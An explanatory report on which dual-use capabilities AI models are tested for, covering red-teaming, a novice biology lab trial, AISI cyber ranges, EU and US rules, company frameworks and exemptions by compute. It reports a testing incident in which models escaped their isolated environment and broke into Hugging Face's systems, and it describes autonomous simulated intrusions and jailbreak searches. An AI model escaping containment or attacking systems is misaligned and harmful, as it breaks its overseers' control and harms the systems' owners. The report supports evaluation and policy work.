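# Which dual-use capabilities AI models must be red-teamed for, and when a narrow scope justifies exemption

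## What is a dual-use capability, and how is a model red-teamed for one?

A dual-use capability is something an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do that is useful for legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help developers fix them or help an intruder break in. A model that can explain why an experiment with viruses failed is useful to both a vaccine researcher and someone planning a biological attack. Export-control officials have long used the term "dual-use" for goods with both civilian and military uses, such as certain chemicals and machine tools.

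Biological weapons and cyber attacks are the two AI dangers that policymakers raise most often, though the official lists are longer. Laws, government programmes and developers' own policies now call for tests of such capabilities in some models, often before release. Many other models do one modest thing, such as transcribing speech, and running a full set of weapons-related tests on each would cost a lot and probably find little. Deciding which models may skip the tests, and on what grounds, is harder than deciding which capabilities to test for.

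### The basic terms

A capability evaluation is any test of what a model can do. It can be as simple as a set of virology exam questions or as elaborate as a trial in which people try to do laboratory work with the model's help.

Red-teaming is an evaluation in which skilled people or programs act as adversaries to find out what harm they can make a model do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, employs red-teamers to look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology.

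Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if one in ten people with only the internet had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about one in three people with the model did.

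Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. It can stay small even where uplift is large. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, to take an example from CSIS, and its user still has no centrifuges and no fissile material. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), applied its draft guidance for developers to marginal risk only, and noted that criminals may already have tools that suit them better than an AI model does. (The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.)

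Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through better prompts, extra tools, more computation or further training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, shows how testers can underrate a model when they limit its computation. AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) per task. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest cyber tasks on every attempt. When AISI lifted the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

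### The stages of an assessment

Practice varies among developers and among governments, but thorough assessments follow roughly the same stages. One example is assessing whether a new general-purpose model could help an intruder take over a company's network.

The testers begin with a threat scenario that names the harm, the person who would attempt it, what that person already has, and the bottleneck the model might remove. Here the person could be a petty criminal who has bought a foothold in the network but lacks the skill to get from there to the valuable data. These details matter because, as CSIS stresses, the same model gives very different help to a novice, a trained expert and a state agency. They also help testers consider the whole chain of events, since serious harm usually takes a series of tasks and a model may help with only a few.

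Quick tests come next. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, AISI used 70 tasks from its suite of short, self-contained cyber tests. Eighteen were within reach of a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 suited a practitioner, and eight required at least ten years of experience. A model that fails the easy tasks, after testers have made a real effort to draw out its abilities, is unlikely to manage a real intrusion. A high score is less conclusive, since a quick benchmark may suggest a danger that more rigorous and realistic tests do not confirm, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute warned.

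A model that scores well therefore moves on to longer tasks. Short puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines, as AISI pointed out in April 2026. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the institute's move from public security puzzles to purpose-built "cyber ranges", simulated networks with realistic layouts and a mix of operating systems. The puzzles were too simple and poorly represented how defenders watch for intruders.

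Then experts try to get the most harmful output they can from the model, with its safeguards removed. Safeguards include training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and filters that block them. Testers remove them because safeguards can fail and because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task, even though the public never gets this version. Red-teamers test separately how well the safeguards hold, with all of them restored.

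The testers compare the results with a threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator has decided in advance that extra precautions begin. This comparison informs the decision on whether the model is released, released with stronger safeguards, restricted to vetted users or held back. The decision soon goes out of date. AISI got clearly stronger cyber results from a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than from the version it had examined before, although the model's name had not changed.

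### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, the realistic test is whether a model helps a person do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked by firewalls, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests). Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no protocols. The staff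 who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main measure, which the team had registered beforehand, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI models completed them (5.2%), as did five people without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they observed, they estimated the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at about 36%.

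Weaker evidence suggests that AI access helped modestly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access raises success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

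The effect was small even though the same generation of models outscored experts on written biology tests. This is partly a problem of elicitation, meaning that participants did not draw out everything the models could do. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and participants in both groups rated YouTube above any single model. The models also contributed to the small effect by frequently proposing wrong sequences and reagents in the cloning task, which a novice could not easily spot. By contrast, AISI's internal studies found that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

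Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case. Their trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the task harder in real life, but participants had only four hours of training in using the models, which a determined person could easily exceed. The field also has no agreed threshold for how much novice uplift is too much. The trial is fair evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models when beginners use them, but it provides little evidence about trained users or the models of late 2026.

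### A simulated attack on a company network

Cyber tests can run without a human participant because the model can act on a computer directly. AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, across four subnets and about 20 machines. The model starts without login credentials and must reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

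In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the early scores. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the scores from that summer, when UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

| Model | Runs completed | Figure from |
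|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5, first reported result | 2 of 10 | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5, as reported in May 2026 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The two most reliable closed models, summer 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | UK AISI and CAISI |

With only ten runs, a difference of one or two completions could be luck, so the average step a model reaches is more informative. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify), reached step 11. The target was easy in that the range has no defenders, no penalty for tripping an alarm, and a route that its builders planted on purpose.

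AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about a simulated company with stronger security controls and no planted route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed runs. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had achieved the best result on The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

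The Zero Energy result has limitations. A fault in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to incidents, and that the testers had turned off one layer of Windows security that clashed with their equipment. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, sees no evidence in the result that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI regards the scores as a minimum, because larger budgets or a human guide might improve them. Both cautions are reasonable. The runs do establish that these models, with their safeguards off, can get through a well-built network on their own when no one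 is responding to incidents.

### What such tests cost

Computing is a small part of the cost of red-teaming. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The demands on people and time are far greater. AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, so the builders must start again. The biology trial took some 22,600 hours of paid participant time (153 people, averaging 37 four-hour sessions each) in a fully equipped laboratory. Two developers released new models while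 it was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Expertise is also scarce. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observed that information about some weapons risks is closely guarded and that a developer may have nobody able to assess them.

Testing itself can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A laboratory that wants to run such tests now also has to pay for strong containment.

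No one can do all this for every model, and spending a month testing a speech transcriber keeps a specialist from testing more dangerous models. But a mistaken exemption also does harm, and with open-weight models the mistake is permanent because the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Scope and the four grounds for exemption

Most claims to exemption are based on a model's narrowness, which can mean either a narrow scope or a narrow intended use. A model's scope is the range of tasks, fields and output types in which it is competent. Its intended use is what the developer means people to do with it. If a company sells a large general-purpose model as a homework tutor, the intended use is narrow, but the scope is as wide as before, and a user can still ask it about network intrusion. The U.S. AI Safety Institute made the same point about general-purpose models, which end up in fields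 that their developers never considered. A case for exemption has to rest on scope, because an adversary can ignore the intended use.

Developers can seek an exemption on four grounds. One is that the model falls outside the definition in the relevant law or policy. The U.S. draft, for instance, took its definition from a presidential order that has since been revoked. The draft covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that apply across a wide range of contexts, which excludes a small model for a single subject. But the institute added in a footnote that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models, so a model outside the definition is not necessarily safe.

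Another ground for exemption is output type. A system that produces only speech or video cannot output working attack software, though speech can convey instructions as well as text can. A developer may also argue that the model works in only one field. A protein-structure model with no networking capability has little need for testing on a cyber range, but its narrow field is no reason to exempt it from biology tests.

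The remaining ground for exemption is that the model is no more capable than one that somebody has already tested, so it adds almost no risk. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 well below the leading models, but they could do so only because they had put it through the same tests. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, whereas the public versions of the stronger American models have safeguards that the testers had to disable. A weaker model that anyone can use for an attack may therefore add more risk than a stronger one that refuses.

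## Which capabilities must be tested, and who says so?

Nearly every list of what AI developers must test for includes biological and cyber capabilities, but these requirements vary widely in how binding they are. A European law requires developers of the most capable models to test them. In the United States, three states require developers to publish safety plans, the federal government offers voluntary reviews, and a bill in Congress would make such reviews mandatory. Developers also make commitments in their own policies, which they can rewrite.

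### The European Union's four compulsory risks

The EU AI Act places its heaviest testing duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose AI model competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and systemic risk is large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks, but it does not list the capabilities to test for.

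*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) lists four "specified systemic risks". The first is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, for instance by making them much easier for people who lack the skills. The second is cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks on targets such as critical infrastructure. The third is loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe and do.

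The Code treats capabilities as sources of risk, distinct from the four risks themselves. It lists 14 capabilities, including offensive cyber skill, long-range planning, tool use and the ability to evade human oversight. One capability can contribute to several risks. For example, a model that works for days without supervision could make a cyber attack easier and also be harder for its developer to control. A provider that examines the four risks properly will therefore test general abilities that sound harmless, such as planning.

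Measure 2.1 of the Code requires a provider that follows the Code to list all four risks, whatever it thinks of its own model, alongside any others it identifies itself. The provider must then analyse every risk on the list. A company that releases a large model for programmers must therefore examine whether the model could help manipulate voters, even if its customers only write code. It may do less testing if it can show that the model is no riskier than an accepted one.

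The provider also searches for other risks to add to the list, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give examples to draw on, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. The provider also has to consider past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and warnings from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

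The provider then decides which of the candidate risks are systemic. Suppose reports suggest that people who talk to a chatbot for hours each day develop delusions. The provider would ask whether the danger is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whether its effect on the EU market is significant, and whether it can spread at scale. If all three hold, the provider analyses the risk in the same way as the risk of a biological attack. This decision depends heavily on the provider's judgement, whereas the provider has no discretion over the four specified risks.

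To analyse each risk, providers write scenarios, run state-of-the-art evaluations, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as people who might misuse it would. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and independent outside evaluators should usually run tests as well. For each of the four specified risks, the provider must also define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For risks the provider added itself, it may use another measure if capability levels aren't suitable.

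The Code's example methods include red-teaming, question sets, simulations and trials with human participants, so a provider could in principle assess manipulation without a red team. But it would struggle to avoid using one, because the Act calls for adversarial testing and the Code requires providers to test their safeguards against people who try to break them.

Signing the Code is optional, but a provider that does not sign must still meet its duties under the Act and demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act itself requires providers to test for systemic risks, and the Code is the official account of which risks those are, so a provider that left out biology or cyber would find the omission very hard to defend.

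### Disclosure laws in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models. The laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Unlike the European approach, they leave the choice of tests largely to the developer and require it to publish its plan.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyber attack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. This list is close to the European one but leaves out manipulation.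 It also covers fewer cyber attacks, because it excludes those in which a criminal uses a model's help but directs every step.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess these risks, and must then follow it. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or what counts as passing. It makes a company's own statement legally binding, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a fair argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against naming the capabilities that developers must test, since lists of those have changed far less than the models have.

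### Voluntary federal reviews and a bill to make them compulsory

No federal rule requires developers to submit a model for testing. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to the government-technology publication MeriTalk. Federal officials finalised voluntary hacking tests in August.

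The American AI Security Act would make this mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026. Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before the first release and before deploying a substantially modified version, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would examine how far a model could help with serious cyber attacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

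The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. After that, release would generally depend on whether the developer had carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its own deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

A month or two is enough for cyber tests that a computer can run and score, but it leaves little time for realistic work in biology. In the novice laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the sessions alone took eight weeks, and the results came out six months later. An NSA review would therefore have to rely on question sets and on whatever the developer had already done.

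Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His point about clearances is strongest for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Yet his bill's list of weapons, as MeriTalk describes it, does not include them.

The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. It will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. It also competes with the FRONTIER Act and with proposals for legislation on the pace of frontier development, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented at the end of November. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the plan OpenAI published a few hours after Amodei's.

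Unlike the usual lists, OpenAI's plan would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to pass a limit, the company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. The limits would apply to a model's general ability, whatever harm it might do, and would be measured mainly by perplexity (how well a model predicts the next part of a text), along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The plan also leaves open who would enforce the limits. For now, it can't replace separate tests for biology and cyber, because a perplexity score doesn't show whether a model can break into a network.

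### How OpenAI decides what to track

Company policies are more explicit than the laws about why a capability belongs on the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest attention for "tracked categories", which the company measures in every release that the policy covers. A capability has to meet five criteria:

- The path from the capability to severe harm must be plausible.
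- Evaluations must be able to measure the capability in a way that closely follows the potential for harm.
- The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The danger must be new, in that the same people could not have caused the same harm at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm must be immediate, or else inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

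The three categories that pass are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors. Each has a High threshold, at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it also requires them during development.

In biology, for example, a model reaches High when it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Testers measure that help against the tools available in 2021. If they instead compared each model with the best one already on sale, every small improvement would look harmless, and a long series of them could bring the industry to a dangerous level without any single model failing the test.

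OpenAI does not necessarily red-team models for every capability on the list. Every covered model first goes through automated tests. If the scores stay below thresholds OpenAI set in advance, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, may end the testing there. If the panel wants more evidence, it can request "deep dives", which include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. Chemical capabilities, which are part of the first category, get even less separate testing, because OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for both.

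Under the measurability criterion, a company can drop a capability from its list because it is unable to test for it. OpenAI used to track nuclear and radiological capabilities, but in 2025 it moved them to a lower tier, "research categories", where it studies a danger without formal thresholds. It did so even though it expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe. A weapon needs fissile material, special equipment and classified knowledge, and nobody can study the whole process outside a classified setting. Dropping a capability for this reason is reasonable for a company that wants meaningful results, but it is also the best argument for having a government agency do the testing.

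### Why persuasion left the list

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in the same revision. The company says that the framework covers only harms that meet its definition of severe, that the risks of persuasion do not, and that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. It now handles them by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, setting rules for how its models behave, and investigating influence operations.

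OpenAI does not go through the five criteria one by one for persuasion, but persuasion clearly fits some of them poorly. Propaganda does its damage slowly and through many people's choices, so investigators can seldom trace thousands of deaths to it, and a society can sometimes correct its effects. Persuasion is also hard to measure outside a test. A test can show whether a model changes the minds of paid volunteers in one conversation, but not whether it could swing an election.

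The European Code has no such filter. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and under the Code. It covers all four of the Code's risks, which brings persuasion back into OpenAI's documents. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the first policy.

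The document treats the four risks unevenly, however. It sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyber offence and CBRN. It also has tiers for loss of control, though most are "exploratory". It has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI explains that its approach to manipulation is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than evaluations before it.

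This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires providers to run evaluations for each specified risk and define measurable tiers for it. The public document is a summary, and the full version sent to the AI Office may contain more. OpenAI also has a point about influence operations, which consist of many accounts acting together and are easier to detect once a model is in use than in a laboratory. Still, a company that signs the Code has agreed to assess manipulation before release, and monitoring afterwards doesn't replace that assessment.

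OpenAI has a statutory duty to follow only the governance framework, which it has designated as its official framework under the California law. The *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of the company's approach, according to its announcement (OpenAI, 2026), but any commitments there that go further than the law are voluntary.

### The other developers, and changes since August 2026

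Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies both used thresholds and safeguards, but their lists of capabilities differed somewhat. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and the automation of AI research. It set none for cyber operations, which the company would investigate further. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might work against their developers' control. Google DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion. The three companies agreed on biology and AI research but disagreed on how to treat the other capabilities.

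OpenAI's list may soon change again. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* connects the announcement with the break-in at Hugging Face and with early evidence about an upcoming model, Astra. The changes also include closer monitoring, which adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

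On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed there. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical, but it judged Astra under the existing framework.

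Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this, and by early December it appears not to have published a replacement for the 2025 version. If the new framework follows the paper, some testing will happen earlier. Nothing in the paper suggests that OpenAI will drop biology or cyber from the list.

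| Instrument | Capabilities or risks named | Testing or disclosure | Binding force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and others that the provider identifies | Testing before release | The Act is law; signing the Code is optional |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | In California: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and serious crimes by an unsupervised model, evading control | Mainly disclosure of the developer's own safety plan, and incident reports | Law |
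| Executive Order 14409 and the August 2026 tests | Hacking, in the August tests | Testing, if the developer agrees | Voluntary |
| American AI Security Act | Cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Government review before release | None yet; in committee |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Testing before release | Company promise, under revision |
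| Anthropic, May 2025 version | CBRN weapons, AI research; cyber under investigation | Testing before release | Company promise |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research, resistance to control | Testing before release | Company promise |

### Why biology and cyber are on nearly every list

Biology and cyber meet OpenAI's five criteria more fully than the other candidates do, although each is weaker on some criteria that the other meets well. The case for biology rests on severity, because an infectious agent spreads and cannot be recalled, while a chemical or radiological attack harms the people near it. The barrier to making a biological weapon is also largely skill, which a language model might supply. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material as well as skill.

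Cyber is on the lists because models now commonly succeed at attacks in tests. A model can carry out an attack itself, since its target is another computer, and it can do so many times at low cost. Having a computer as the target also makes testing comparatively simple, because evaluators can check whether the model reached, for example, a protected database. By late 2026 AISI had watched several models take over simulated company networks without human help. No comparable result exists for biology, where the largest trial with novices found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025. Biology is on the lists because even a rare success could be disastrous, far more damaging than most cyberattacks.

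A small number of people can do great harm in both fields. Samwald and colleagues include this asymmetry among the features that make a risk systemic, together with speed and the difficulty of reversing the damage. These capabilities call for tests before release because a developer may find out too late about a harm that needs only one person to succeed once, whereas one that needs thousands of willing participants leaves time to notice and react.

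Governments already had agencies for weapons and computer security, with staff who could write tests and judge the results. Once one government or company had published good tests for biology and cyber, others could borrow them, which helped make these two areas the core of every later list. No equivalent agency exists for manipulation, and tests for loss of control are still at an early stage.

This core is smaller than the official categories suggest. CBRN covers four kinds of weapon, but OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations and is still developing its threat models for nuclear and radiological risks. Of the specific capabilities on these lists, biological assistance and hacking have the most developed tests. A developer seeking an exemption will most often have to explain why its model doesn't need testing for these two.

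### The harms that the lists leave out

Critics object that the lists concentrate on disasters that have not happened and neglect harms that AI already causes. People use image generators to make sexual pictures of classmates and colleagues, fraudsters clone the voices of their victims' relatives, and models that screen job applicants or tenants can discriminate against whole groups. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organisation in Washington, made this objection in comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the standards agency that houses the government's AI testing centre. Critics argue that if expert testers are scarce, a government that assigns them all to pandemics and power cuts is choosing to put off helping people who are being hurt now.

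Defenders of the lists reply that these documents were never meant to cover every harm. OpenAI says that it set a high bar deliberately and that its other safeguards deal with many risks below it. Common harms are also visible and can be corrected after release, because victims complain, journalists investigate, courts hear cases, and a developer can change a model that it still controls. Testing before release is most valuable for harms such as an epidemic, where correction would come too late. On this view, discrimination and fraud need firm rules and monitoring rather than a red team that specialises in weapons.

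The reply justifies testing for biology and cyber first. It is a weaker justification for requiring no pre-release tests of other capabilities, because the definitions of which harms count partly decide which capabilities get tested. If a model helped run a scam that cost a million people $2,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, twice California's threshold for catastrophic damage. But the law counts damage from a single incident, and a million separate frauds would probably not qualify. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable would probably also exclude some injuries that build up over years.

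The speed of correction also varies more than the reply implies. A developer can patch a hosted image generator within days, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Nor can a victim recall a picture that has spread. The argument that tests matter most where harm is irreversible therefore supports testing models for intimate images before release.

The European Code partly addresses the critics' concerns by including discrimination, privacy, sexual images of children and intimate images without consent in its search for further risks. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Small and old models can already produce intimate images, so a provider could argue that the risk its new model adds is not systemic. The search may leave out the most common harms because so many models can cause them.

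An exemption from biological and cyber testing should therefore be taken to cover only those risks. A small model that only generates pictures of people has little to do with viruses or network intrusion, so sending it to a weapons expert would be wasteful. But it is also among the most likely tools for making intimate images of people without their consent, and its exemption from weapons tests is not evidence that it is safe in that respect.

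## Which models do these duties cover?

Most AI models never go through a risk assessment, because the definitions in the laws and policies leave them out. These definitions have to use facts that a developer can establish early and easily, such as the amount of computation used in training or the company's revenue. Such facts don't measure danger directly, so every definition covers some harmless models and misses some risky ones.

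### The European test of generality

The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing (red-teaming) only for general-purpose models that are also classified as having systemic risk. Providers of other general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products, regardless of how the company markets it. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

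Developers can't measure a model against that wording, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an "indicative criterion" based partly on training compute, the total number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A model meets the criterion if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or produce images or video from text. Computer code counts as text.

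The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a large amount of data. It singled out language because a model that can use language is able to communicate, store knowledge and reason, so it can usually do more kinds of task than one that only makes pictures. When the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

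The criterion settles most cases, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says it is "not an absolute rule". A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a broadly capable model is general-purpose even if it doesn't meet the criterion.

### Large models that are still narrow

Most of the Commission's examples of excluded models use 10^24 FLOP of training compute, ten times the threshold. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it generates text. Neither are models that can only read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in damaged parts of pictures or compose songs from a prompt with lyrics. A model for sound effects may produce some speech, but the speech doesn't stay coherent through even a brief conversation. Models for chess or weather fail both parts of the test, because they don't generate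 language or pictures and do only one kind of thing. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of internet text is probably general-purpose.

These exclusions depend on what a model can do. The European Commission describes each excluded model as trained "specifically" for its task, but also requires that it can competently do little else. If a company adapts a large language model into a transcriber that still answers chemistry questions, the product is general-purpose, whatever the company calls it. The Commission's examples don't include a biology model or a coding model, and a narrow set of tasks is much harder to define for both.

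The Act does not require red-teaming for a model excluded at this step, even one that could do serious harm in its field. It requires red-teaming only for models with systemic risk, which are a class of general-purpose models, so a narrow model does not qualify however much compute its developer used. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

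### Calculating training compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token of training text: about two to process the token and about four to work out how the parameters should change. The approximation suits "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

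One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about a quarter below the 10^23 threshold. The same model would have reached the threshold if trained on about 4.4 trillion tokens. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, but even a figure 30% higher would be 9.8 × 10^22, still just under the threshold.

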